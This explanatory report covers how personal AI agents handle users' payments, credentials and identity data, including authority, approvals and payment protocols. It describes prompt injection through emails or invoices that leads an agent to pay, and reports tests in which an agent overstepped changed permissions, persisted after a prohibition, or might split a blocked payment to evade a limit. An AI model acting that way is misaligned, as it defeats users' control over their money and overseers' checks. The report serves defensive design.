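# How a personal AI agent should handle its user's financial and identity data

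## What a personal agent can reach and how money moves

A personal AI agent is an AI model that acts for one user through tools such as email, a web browser, bank connections and a payment wallet. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent takes a goal, such as finding out why an internet bill went up, and carries out the steps itself. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technology for the US research centre FinRegLab, describes such systems as ones that take in new information and perform self-directed tasks, possibly with little human involvement after someone has set the objective. The survey adds that firms use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for software that can only give advice. The difference matters because bad advice about money does harm only if the user follows it, whereas an agent that can pay a bill or send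 a document may do harm before the user knows about it.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and a program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model the provider's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools that describes what each one does and what inputs it takes. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, the model might call a tool to search the inbox for messages from the internet company. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next call, perhaps for the last six months of bank transactions. The loop ends when the model writes a reply instead of a call, or when the program stops it.

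The model can reach the bank only through a tool call, so the surrounding program can refuse a call, cap its amount or hold it until the user answers. Unlike a limit written only in the model's instructions, these limits do not depend on the model's judgement. Language models sample their output from a probability distribution, as Quick and colleagues explain, so the same request can lead to different steps on different days.

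The loop also mixes information. Whatever a tool returns normally stays in the text the model works from, so an account number found in a search for one purpose may still be there when the model fills in a form for another.

### What consumer agents could reach by late 2026

The agent that OpenAI released in 2025 could already work with email, calendars and any website the user had logged it into. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International worried about this access because such tools become more useful the more personal data they can read. The agent needed the user's approval for purchases, and Quick and colleagues report that OpenAI trained it to refuse some high-risk tasks, including bank transfers.

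In 2026 the large providers added direct connections to financial data. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities in accounts the user connects, but not full account numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) describes a similar connection, with up to two years of transactions. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Google's Gemini can analyse spending too. ChatGPT also reads tax documents and estimates what the user owes. The ChatGPT and Claude connections are read-only. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's finance feature cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, open or close accounts, or file taxes.

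Agents pay through separate tools. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can buy things by card through ChatGPT Wallet if the user approves each purchase, and that since December 2, 2026 they can sign in to websites with saved passwords. A read-only bank connection can't move money, but an agent that signs in to a website to read information can also use any button the site offers the customer. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) names Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan among the companies that block agents altogether.

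How much such an agent does without asking is a separate matter from what it can reach. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, distinguish four levels of autonomy:

- At level 0 the agent only advises, and people take every action.
- At level 1 it carries out types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
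- At level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review its work from time to time.
- At level 3 people set goals and constraints and look at no single transaction.

The mainstream products of late 2026 rank low on this scale. A wallet that needs the user's approval for every purchase falls below level 1, and Mao and colleagues would not count it as an autonomous financial agent, because their definition requires the agent to work without approval of each transaction. That may change, since Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, with limits on spending, category or period. Such an arrangement would be level 1 or 2, depending on how wide the limits are.

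### Ana's agent

Ana is an invented user in the United States whose agent can read and answer her email. It can also view her bank account and pay by card or bank transfer. It holds her tax folder, which contains past returns, wage statements, a scan of her passport, and the Social Security numbers of Ana and her son, whom she claims as a dependent.

This is more than the finance features of ChatGPT or Claude permit, since neither can send a transfer, but less than some people already give their agents. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source program that Mao and colleagues discuss, can give a model direct control of a cryptocurrency wallet's private keys.

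### Credentials, payment tokens, identity data and financial records

Calling everything in Ana's accounts "sensitive data", as people tend to, is too coarse for an agent, because the damage from a leak depends on what leaked.

| What the agent holds | Examples from Ana's accounts | What a stranger could do with it | What Ana can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential: proves identity or opens an account | Passwords, one-time codes, her real card number, the access token behind her bank connection | Sign in or pay as Ana | Change it, cancel it or let it expire |
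| Payment token: stands in for the card number under set conditions | A substitute number for one purchase | Little, outside those conditions | Cancel the token and keep the card |
| Identity data: identifies her to institutions | Social security number, date of birth, passport | Apply for credit or file a tax return in her name | Freeze her credit files and watch for misuse |
| Financial records: describe her money | Balances, transactions, wage statements | Learn her income and habits, and deceive her more convincingly | Very little, though the records go out of date |

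A stolen card number is a nuisance, but the bank cancels it and sends a new card within days. A payment token avoids most of that trouble. In the version Constantin describes, the card network issues a substitute with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent ever has the real ones.

A social security number is much harder to replace than a card number. The US Social Security Administration assigns a new one only in rare cases, and it keeps the old number on file and links the two. Lenders, employers and the tax authority may hold the old number for decades. A date of birth cannot change at all. Ana's agent should therefore treat both as more dangerous to expose than her card number, even though the card number is what spends money. The loss from a stolen card is usually limited and soon over, while a thief can use a social security number this year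 and again in ten years.

Financial records can help someone impersonate an account holder, even though nobody can pay with a list of transactions. Some banks check a caller's identity by asking about recent payments or the last digits of an account number, and Anthropic lists both the last four digits and the transaction history among the things Claude sees. A person who obtained these records could misuse them elsewhere, even if a read-only connection limits what software can do inside the account.

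A single document or inbox can also contain several of these kinds of data. A tax return, for example, includes both financial and identity data. OpenAI tries to separate the two in Tax Checkup, a feature that estimates a user's tax. Software extracts the figures from an uploaded document and tries to remove social security numbers before anything reaches the model. OpenAI warns that the model may still receive the number from a file the user uploaded in another conversation, or from Gmail or a web page. Banks and shops also email Ana one-time codes and password-reset links, so an agent with permission only to read her messages can often get what it needs to enter her other accounts.

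### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Everyday banking combines the two, because a customer who has proved her identity may do nearly anything with her own account. An agent needs them to be separate.

In ChatGPT's credit-report feature, the user first verifies her identity and then authorises access to her credit data, both in a form that belongs to Experian, the credit bureau. OpenAI tells users to enter their personal details and verification codes in that form, never in the conversation, and it receives only the connection status and the data the user has released. To connect Claude to her bank, Ana would likewise sign in to the bank herself through Plaid, a service that connects apps to banks, and then approve read-only access, so the model never receives her password.

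If Ana gives the agent her password instead, the bank's website checks it and opens a session with all of her powers. The bank treats the agent as Ana and has no separate decision on record about what the agent may do. Keverenge reports that Bank of America has warned customers against sharing their banking passwords with AI assistants, and this unrestricted access is a good reason for the warning. Password managers solve part of the problem. When a dot signs in through 1Password, the model does not see the password, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). This protects the password but does not reduce what the session allows.

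A correct sign-in and a sensible permission do not show where the idea for an action came from. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that neither the user nor the agent's provider wrote, such as an email, an invoice or a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the content it reads as parts of one text, and may follow an instruction in the content as if the user had given it. If this happened to Ana's agent, her bank would receive a properly authenticated request for a permitted kind of transfer, and nothing in the request would look wrong. Providers have defences, but Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its own reduce the risk without removing it.

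### How far a payment can be reversed

If an agent makes a wrong payment, as when Ana's agent pays a false $400 invoice, the damage depends heavily on how the money was sent. Mao and colleagues complain that researchers who study attacks on language models often treat finance as just another application and overlook its distinctive features, starting with the fact that many transactions can't be reversed.

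If the agent paid by card, Ana has a fairly good chance of getting her money back. In a card payment, the seller's bank asks Ana's bank for the money. Her bank approves the request (the card industry calls this approval an "authorisation", a narrower use of the word), and the money usually follows a day or more later. If she then reports fraud, or goods that were defective or never arrived, the card networks' rules let her bank take the money back from the seller's bank. This is called a chargeback, and the seller can contest it with evidence. US law also caps a cardholder's own loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Paying by token doesn't necessarily weaken these protections. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that existing card protections continue for eligible disputes.

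Chargebacks apply only to eligible disputes, and a change of mind is not one. If the agent buys the wrong size of shoe and Ana approved the order, she depends on the shop's returns policy. If the agent buys gift cards and emails the codes to a scammer, the shop has strong grounds to contest any dispute because it delivered what it sold.

With a bank transfer, Ana's bank instead pushes the money to the payee's bank. A wire or instant payment is final once it reaches the payee, which takes seconds for an instant payment. Her bank can ask for the money back, but the payee generally has to agree, and a thief will have emptied the account by then. ACH, the slower US system for routine transfers, lets a sender reverse a payment within five banking days, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong amount.

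Ana might still get a refund, but unlike in a reversal, her own bank would bear the loss. US law generally protects consumers against electronic transfers they did not authorise, but gives much less help to people tricked into sending money themselves. Britain has required banks to reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000, since October 2024. A payment by an agent fits neither category well, because Ana did not send it herself, but her own software did, with her permission to make payments. Quick and colleagues found that banks, merchants and developers all wanted clearer rules on who is responsible for such errors. Until those rules exist, an agent with any doubt about a payee does less harm by paying with the card.

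Cryptocurrency offers the least protection. Anyone who holds a wallet's private key can sign a transaction, which a network of computers then adds to a shared ledger. After a short time, nobody can practically remove it, and there is no bank to complain to. The issuers of some digital coins can freeze them, but that helps only if someone reports the theft before the thief moves or exchanges the coins.

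Ana's agent has no such wallet, but developers are using this technology to build payments between machines. With x402, a method that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, a web server responds to an agent's request with a demand for payment, and the agent pays and sends the request again, with no person involved. Escrow can substitute for the missing chargeback. A program holds the money until an evaluator, which may be an AI agent, confirms that the seller has delivered. Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the evaluator defeats this protection. They also cite an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification.

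## Access and authority

Ana's agent can pay any bill that reaches her inbox, but it has authority to pay only the bills she has permitted it to pay. Having a password or a bank connection does not give it that authority.

### The four parts of a permission

A complete permission covers an action, a purpose, a limit and a duration. Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Pay the internet company's bill each month, up to $90, until my contract ends in March." The action is to pay a bill, the purpose is to keep her home internet running, the limit is $90 a month to one company, and the duration is until her contract ends in March. If the company then bills her $85 for a phone she never ordered, the agent has no authority to pay, even if the payee, amount and date fit the permission, because the phone has nothing to do with keeping her internet running.

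A credential carries almost none of this information. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a cryptographic key proves only possession and does not identify the person operating the agent.

People who employ human assistants have the same problem, and the law of agency has dealt with it for centuries. When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), the law distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An assistant has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes his principal wants, based on what she has said or done. This includes small steps the task requires, even if she never mentioned them. He has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe he is authorized.

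For example, Ana might introduce an assistant to a furniture shop as the person who buys for her, but privately tell him to spend no more than $500. If he orders a $2,000 table, he has exceeded his actual authority. The shop can probably still hold Ana to the order, since she presented him as her buyer and the shop had no reason to suspect a limit.

An AI model is not an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and Lin and colleagues also conclude that a person or organisation has to answer for what an AI agent does. The distinction between actual and apparent authority is still a good guide to how the model should behave. A website that accepts Ana's password is in much the same position as the furniture shop, because it can check her login but not her private instructions.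 Her agent should therefore go by its actual authority and not treat a site's acceptance of a request as evidence that Ana wants it.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Ana tells her agent to stop using a shop account but the agent's browser stays signed in, the shop will keep accepting orders. She needs to withdraw the permission with both the agent and the shop.

### What each kind of access allows

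| Access | What the agent could do beyond its authority | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Nearly anything Ana can do on the site, including changing her contact details | Ana, by changing the password; the bank, if it notices something odd |
| Persistent signed-in session | Anything the site allows without a fresh check, until the session ends | Ana, by signing out every device; the site; the agent's provider, by closing the browser |
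| Read-only bank connection | Read more than the task needs and pass it on | Ana, the connection service or the bank, by disconnecting |
| Scoped, revocable token | Use a permitted action for the wrong purpose | The bank or payment firm, on every request; Ana, by revoking the token |

A persistent session is only a little safer than a shared password. After a user signs in, the site stores a small file (a cookie) in the browser and treats anyone using that browser as the customer. Each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer and browser, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so Ana could not end a dot's session by closing her laptop. Changing her password does not always end it either. Some sites ask for a new code before a transfer or a change of address, which helps if the agent cannot read the code in her email.

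An agent with a read-only bank connection, such as ChatGPT's, can still look at more than it needs. If Ana asks why her internet bill went up, the agent needs to see only a few payments to one company, but a search of her whole history would also show payments to her pharmacy and her lawyer. Disconnecting the account stops further reading but does not undo earlier access.

A scoped token is a credential that works only for listed actions. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0:

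1. The app sends Ana to her bank's own website, where she signs in and sees what the app is asking for.
2. If she agrees, the bank gives the app a token, a long string of characters that it links to the permissions she approved and usually to an expiry date.
3. The app attaches the token to each request, and the bank refuses anything outside those permissions.
4. If Ana withdraws her consent, the bank stops accepting the token.

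Many read-only bank connections are tokens of this kind. Tokens can also let an agent start a payment by a method the user has already approved, as described in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

A token can easily specify amounts, payees and expiry dates, but usually not purposes. If Ana's agent had a token to pay the internet company up to $90 a month, the $85 charge for the phone would go through.

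### Open-banking rules

Where Ana banks partly determines whether she can get a token instead of handing over her password. Open banking refers to arrangements that let customers share account data, and sometimes start payments, through other companies.

The United States has the least settled rules. A 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement it. The rule would have required banks to share data for free with any app the customer authorised. The app could have collected only the data it reasonably needed for the service the customer requested, and would have had to renew the authorisation every year. Banks sued, and the bureau, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the original rule in the meantime.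 That left banks and connection services such as Plaid to settle access by contract, and JPMorgan negotiated fees for access to its customers' data.

Since 2018, banks in the European Union have had to give licensed firms free access to payment accounts if the customer consents. A firm that reads accounts may use the data only for the service the customer explicitly asked for, and a firm that starts payments may not change the amount or the payee. The customer normally has to authenticate with the bank again every 180 days to keep a data connection open. EU legislators reached a provisional deal on replacement rules in November 2025. The European Commission's original proposal would require banks to give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw every permission.

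Britain kept the EU's basic structure after it left, but customers renew consent with the app every 90 days instead of with the bank. Britain has also gone further on payments by introducing variable recurring payments, which let a customer authorise a provider once to make a series of payments, within a maximum for each payment and each period. Large banks have offered these since 2022 for transfers between a customer's own accounts, and the industry planned to extend them to household bills in 2026. Of these arrangements, variable recurring payments come closest to Ana's instruction about the internet bill, because the bank itself would restrict the payee and enforce the $90 limit.

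### Fixed rules between the agent and the money

Davidovic and Tourpe argue more broadly for keeping such checks separate from the model. They divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent uses the model to work out what the user wants, search, compare options and draft a payment instruction. In the authorisation layer, software tests the instruction against fixed rules, such as spending limits, sanctions lists and signed records of what the user has permitted. If the software rejects the instruction, the agent can revise it and try again. In the settlement layer, the payment system moves the money exactly as instructed.

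One of the paper's examples is a user who asks an agent to buy the latest book on some subject as soon as it comes out, at the best price on any platform. A language model is good at the judgement needed to find the book, but checking that the price is under $40 requires no judgement.

Davidovic and Tourpe mainly argue that payment systems need predictable results, which language models do not guarantee. Under most payment law, each payment should also trace back to an instruction that the account holder authorised. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it afterwards. Developers can make a model's output less random, but Davidovic and Tourpe argue that its decisions still wouldn't follow a rule that a court could apply to a single transaction. Any check also has to come before the payment, since many payments cannot be reversed.

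Davidovic and Tourpe propose this division as a design and do not claim that every payment system works this way. They accept that people choose the rules and that AI can inform them, for example by scoring a payment for fraud. They also concede that agents could do limited work in the settlement layer, with some loss of legal certainty.

The argument for fixed rules is convincing for anything a rule can express as a number, a date or a list, but much weaker for purpose. The charge for the phone would pass every check in the authorisation layer, because the agent's mistake was about what Ana wanted. Fixed rules limit how much such a misunderstanding can cost, but the agent still has to avoid it in the intent layer.

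Letting the agent revise a rejected instruction is also risky. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots, persisted in 15% to 17% of runs after a warning prohibited an action. The rate depended on how much time or reasoning the testers allowed. If a rule blocks a $300 payment, the agent might send two payments of $150, so a limit on each payment also needs a limit on the total.

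### Instructions as evidence of what the user wants

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, is the most detailed public guidance on the intent layer. The October 29, 2026 revision puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values.

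An instruction can be incomplete or badly worded, so the model also has to consider its purpose. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gave the example of a user who asks for a tidier computer desktop and loses the files on it. It said the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask where necessary.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent may not act on Ana's wishes merely because it is confident that it knows them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) sums up the Spec's new approach as grasping what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. However, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model may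 point out a consequence Ana has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action, which would cover the two payments of $150.

Instructions are also ranked. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI defended this ranking before the revision in *our approach to the model spec*, arguing that if models chose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, it would become a judge of morality for everyone who uses them.

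OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new part on memories and other context, which matters for an agent that works for the same person for months. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A one-time request does not become a standing preference unless the user says so. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying a company whose bank details have changed.

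Hardly anyone would disagree with that example. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### "Handle my bills"

Suppose Ana tells her agent only "Handle my bills." She has given a purpose and implied an action, but set no limit or end date. The agent can reasonably take this to cover paying her usual bills when they are due and taking the small steps this requires, such as finding an invoice in her email or querying a duplicate charge.

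Switching Ana's internet supplier goes well beyond paying her bill. Suppose the agent finds the same speed for $25 a month less. Switching would end one contract and start another, perhaps with a cancellation fee and a credit check that needs her social security number. The agent should tell her about the offer but not accept it for her, even if it is almost certain she would agree, because that is still only a prediction. If she had said "Get my bills down", the agent could have asked her current supplier for a discount. It should still ask her before signing a new contract, because she may care about something besides the price, such as an email address that comes with the old one.

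A disputed bill is harder. Say the internet bill is $140, and the agent finds an email in which Ana told the company that $60 of it is wrong. The agent has good reason to doubt that she meant "Handle my bills" to include the $60, even though the instruction literally covers the full amount. One could object that the email is only context, which the Spec does not allow to override an instruction, but Ana wrote it herself about this specific charge, while her instruction was general. The agent should ask her about the $60 well before the due date, since a late payment may bring a fee, and offer to pay the undisputed $80 in the meantime.

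A hint in Ana's email is enough reason for the agent to stop and ask her, because answering takes her a few seconds. The agent should never take a hint as permission to do more than she has allowed, because she might be bound by the result for the length of a contract.

Whether the agent may reuse last month's permission depends on what the permission covered. If Ana agreed in November to pay a plumber $300, her permission ended with that payment, and a second invoice in December needs a new one. "Handle my bills" is a standing permission, so it covers December's electricity bill, even if the bill is a few dollars higher than November's. It does not cover a payment to an account number the company has never used before. Permission to use data is limited in the same way. If Ana let the agent open her tax folder in November to check one figure, it may not go back in December to copy her social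 security number onto a supplier's form.

### Permissions that change during the work

In September 2026, OpenAI tested how well dots keep to their authority when it changes. Dots can work for long periods, so a permission may end during a task. Each of the 49 episodes in the first test contained one task, and something changed partway through, such as the user revoking a permission or changing the scope of the work. Dots responded correctly in 45 episodes (91.8%), including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. The boundary was partly ambiguous in the other four, so those errors may come from the test as much as from the agent.

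Passing all 17 is a good result, but the sample is small. An agent that misses one in six such changes would still pass all 17 almost one time in twenty.

In a harder test, the agent's permissions often changed from one task to the next without anyone telling it. Each episode had an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and a final task, all in the same workspace. The agent had to work out what it was allowed to do from business records, earlier decisions, common sense and its confirmation policy (the written rules for when to ask the user). OpenAI found no severe violations, such as a serious leak or a substantial loss. Moderate violations, in which the agent went beyond the task without serious consequences, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten.

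The rate rises partly because a longer chain gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would mean about 1.3% per task, and about 14% of twelve-task samples would contain violations. The actual figure was higher, which suggests that each task becomes riskier as the history behind it grows, although the difference could be chance. An explicit reasoning budget improved the results in the longer chains but made little difference in the shorter ones.

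OpenAI says a reasonable user may not strongly object to the moderate violations, such as editing a shared document or carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. That seems too relaxed for an agent with access to a tax folder, because the second example would include copying Ana's social security number from her tax return into a message to the internet company. A provider can reduce this risk by starting each task with only the information it needs, so that less depends on the model ignoring unrelated data.

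OpenAI also uses a second model, called auto-review, to check certain actions before they run. To test it, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's words permitting it. Auto-review caught most of these actions, but did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. The second model has to interpret the same unclear words as the first, so the agent has to ask Ana when her words could be read as either giving permission or not.

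## What counts as a valid approval

If an agent asks its user a vague question, the permission it gets is also vague. Suppose a contractor who retiled Ana's bathroom emails her an invoice for $1,840. Her agent writes, "The tile invoice came in, should I take care of it?" and Ana answers, "Sure." She may not have seen the total, and she doesn't know which account the money will go to.

### What a yes must contain

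Before Ana approves a payment, she has to see the payee, the amount and the purpose. She might think she is paying a $300 deposit if the amount is missing, and she can't notice that the money is going to an account she doesn't recognise unless she sees the payee. The purpose is the easiest to leave out because a payment goes through without it. But if Harbor Tile has done two jobs for her, she can't tell from "$1,840 to Harbor Tile" which one she is paying for.

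Ana's approval covers only that payment, just as her earlier permission covered only paying the plumber. If it also covered similar actions, she would have to consider everything it might later justify, which nobody can do in a few seconds.

An approval should also expire soon and work only once. If Ana approves the payment on Monday and the agent makes it on Friday, she may have found a cracked tile in the meantime and decided to withhold the money. Single use matters most when something fails, such as when the bank's reply gets lost and the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Retrying with a reusable approval might pay Harbor Tile twice. With a single-use approval, the retry succeeds only if the first attempt never reached the bank.

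The agent must not be able to approve its own actions. The model can write "Ana approved this" whether or not she did, so the program around it should accept an approval only through a channel the model cannot read from or write to, such as a fingerprint check on Ana's phone. A code sent to her inbox would not qualify, because her agent reads her email.

Finally, the text on the screen has to come from the actual transaction. An agent could misread $1,840 as $1,480, show Ana the lower figure in its summary and send the higher one to the bank. The program avoids this by building the screen from the payment order it is about to send. A payment order includes the payee and the amount, but rarely a reason. The program can copy the invoice number and the description of the work from the invoice, and show any explanation from the agent separately, labeled as the agent's.

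### Dynamic linking

European payment firms have followed most of these conditions for years. EU law requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, which means a check based on at least two of three things: something the payer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). For online payments it adds dynamic linking, which makes an approval valid only for the exact amount and payee that the payer saw. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the detailed rules. With a banking app, the process usually goes like this:

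1. The app shows the customer the amount and the payee.
2. The customer authenticates, for example with a fingerprint that unlocks a secret key on the phone.
3. The app uses the key to compute a code from the amount and the payee.
4. The bank checks the code against the payment order and accepts it once. If the amount or the payee has changed, the code is invalid.

The bank must also protect what the customer sees on the screen against tampering from the time it generates the code until the code is used. It must be impossible to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one. The regulation does not prescribe a technology. Its preamble lists digital signatures among the acceptable methods (European Commission, 2018), so the signature schemes companies are now building for agents could qualify in principle.

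Dynamic linking does not cover a payment's purpose, so a bank can follow the rule while the customer pays for the wrong job. For batches, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, but read literally, the rule also doesn't fix how much each payee gets. If Ana approved $1,840 for Harbor Tile and $60 for her internet company in one step, the two amounts could be swapped without changing the total or the payees. An agent's approval screen should therefore tie each amount to its payee.

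The United States has no equivalent rule for consumer payments, so Ana's bank largely decides for itself how to check a transfer.

### What the new EU rules change

The EU's replacement rules on approvals are in a new Payment Services Regulation. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on October 29, 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still has to vote on the text at second reading, so it is not yet law.

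The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in its April 2026 compromise text, keeps dynamic linking, which means online payment orders still need authentication linked to a specific amount and payee. It extends this requirement to in-shop phone payments that need an internet connection, although firms may use other measures with the same effect. It also requires strong authentication for further actions, including remotely ordering a new tokenised payment instrument and raising its spending limit. Without this requirement, an agent signed in to a bank's website could expand its own powers by changing a setting.

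The details may still change, since the European Banking Authority has to draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force.

In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) argues that an agent's purchase can't avoid strong authentication as a "merchant-initiated" payment, the category that covers many subscriptions. The exception applies only to payments "without any interaction or involvement of the payer", and a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. In *Chat and app orders are not MOTO* (Berryman, 2026), he argues that an order typed into a chat can't avoid strong authentication as a mail or telephone order either.

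According to the law firm Linklaters, the new rules will also treat a transaction that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised, and the payment firm will be liable. It is unclear whether this would cover a case where a prompt injection leads an agent to prepare the wrong payment and the user then approves it.

### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, initially for US Pro subscribers. Suppose Ana uses it to have a dot buy a shower head. She has added her card once, and the dot finds the product and takes it to the checkout. According to Constantin, Ana must approve each purchase by reviewing the items, the total and the card, and then passing a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, explains that the card network issues the payment token only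 after she approves. The charge then goes to Ana's real card, and the wallet records what she allowed the dot to buy.

The best part of the design is that no token exists until Ana approves, so before then the dot has nothing from the wallet to pay with. This is much safer than giving the model a working card number and telling it to wait for approval. The dot also can't give the approval itself, because it runs in the cloud and the fingerprint check happens on Ana's device.

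How well Ana's approval protects her afterwards depends on what the token allows. If the token worked at any shop and for any amount, the total could rise after she had approved it. Payment firms can prevent this by tying the token to a seller. In the arrangement PayPal documents for purchases through apps in ChatGPT, OpenAI's token request includes an "allowance" containing the seller's ID. Braintree, PayPal's payment processor, validates the allowance before issuing the token.

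A fingerprint shows that Ana was there, but not that she read the approval screen, and people who see many such screens tend to stop reading them. OpenAI's plan to let users set limits in advance would remove most of these screens. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that biometric checks and "clear records of authorization" would still protect purchases made within those limits. Under this plan, Ana would approve a set of conditions before the agent had chosen anything.

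### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for both situations. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and any later change to the signed text makes the signature invalid.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Because of this, ordinary software has to carry out every check, even if the shop or payment firm also uses AI. The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that may not involve a language model at all. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

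1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a checkout, a list of items and prices that the shop has signed.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the payment firms. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone altered the checkout.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user, who approves and signs both mandates.
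4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the firm that holds the user's card details. The firm checks it and returns a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the shop this credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the hash with its own checkout and takes the payment.

This is close to dynamic linking, but it covers the items as well as the amount and payee. The hash ties Ana's approval to one basket, so a shop that swapped the shower head for a cheaper model would need a new signature.

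A user who is away at the time of purchase cannot sign the finished basket, but can sign constraints in advance. Worldline, a payment processor, gives the example of a shopper who wants limited-edition sneakers from one shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. In the current version of AP2, the shopper signs "open" mandates that list these constraints and name the agent's public key. When the sneakers go on sale, the agent fills in the final, "closed" mandates and signs them itself. The shop and the payment firms then check that the shopper named the agent's key and that the purchase meets every constraint. They see only the constraints they need for their checks, so the shop need not learn the shopper's maximum price.

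In this mode the agent gives the final yes, so an open mandate is a standing permission, not an approval. AP2 compensates in part by recommending that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule is meant to stop one permission from being used to buy two pairs of sneakers. It is odd, though, to give this duty to the agent, the one party the protocol does not trust. The firm that holds the card details could enforce the limit more reliably by keeping a list of the mandates it has already honoured.

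European law is a further obstacle when the user is absent. The usual test for dynamic linking requires an exact amount, so the shopper's signature on "less than €250" cannot meet it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers strong authentication impossible if a payment is made without the customer present. However, Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that a customer might authenticate once, when setting up the agent, which would then pay with tokens. Berryman thinks the new regulation could allow a standing mandate, but the customer would have to give it to the shop itself, and when an agent compares many shops, the chosen one is not known in advance.

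The card networks are building similar schemes. Mastercard worked with Google to develop one called Verifiable Intent, and the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that in May 2026 both it and AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments working group, and OpenAI and Google are among the chairs of its authentication working group. American Express has its own programme for agent purchases, and ChatGPT Wallet was the first product to use it.

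### "The user signed it, so the user authorised it"

Worldline tells shops that a signed mandate gives them "cryptographic certainty" that the agent is authorised to act. The argument behind such claims has four premises:

1. The signature is the user's own.
2. The user saw what she was signing.
3. What she saw included everything that mattered to her decision.
4. The payment matches what she signed.

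If all four are true, it seems to follow that she authorised the payment.

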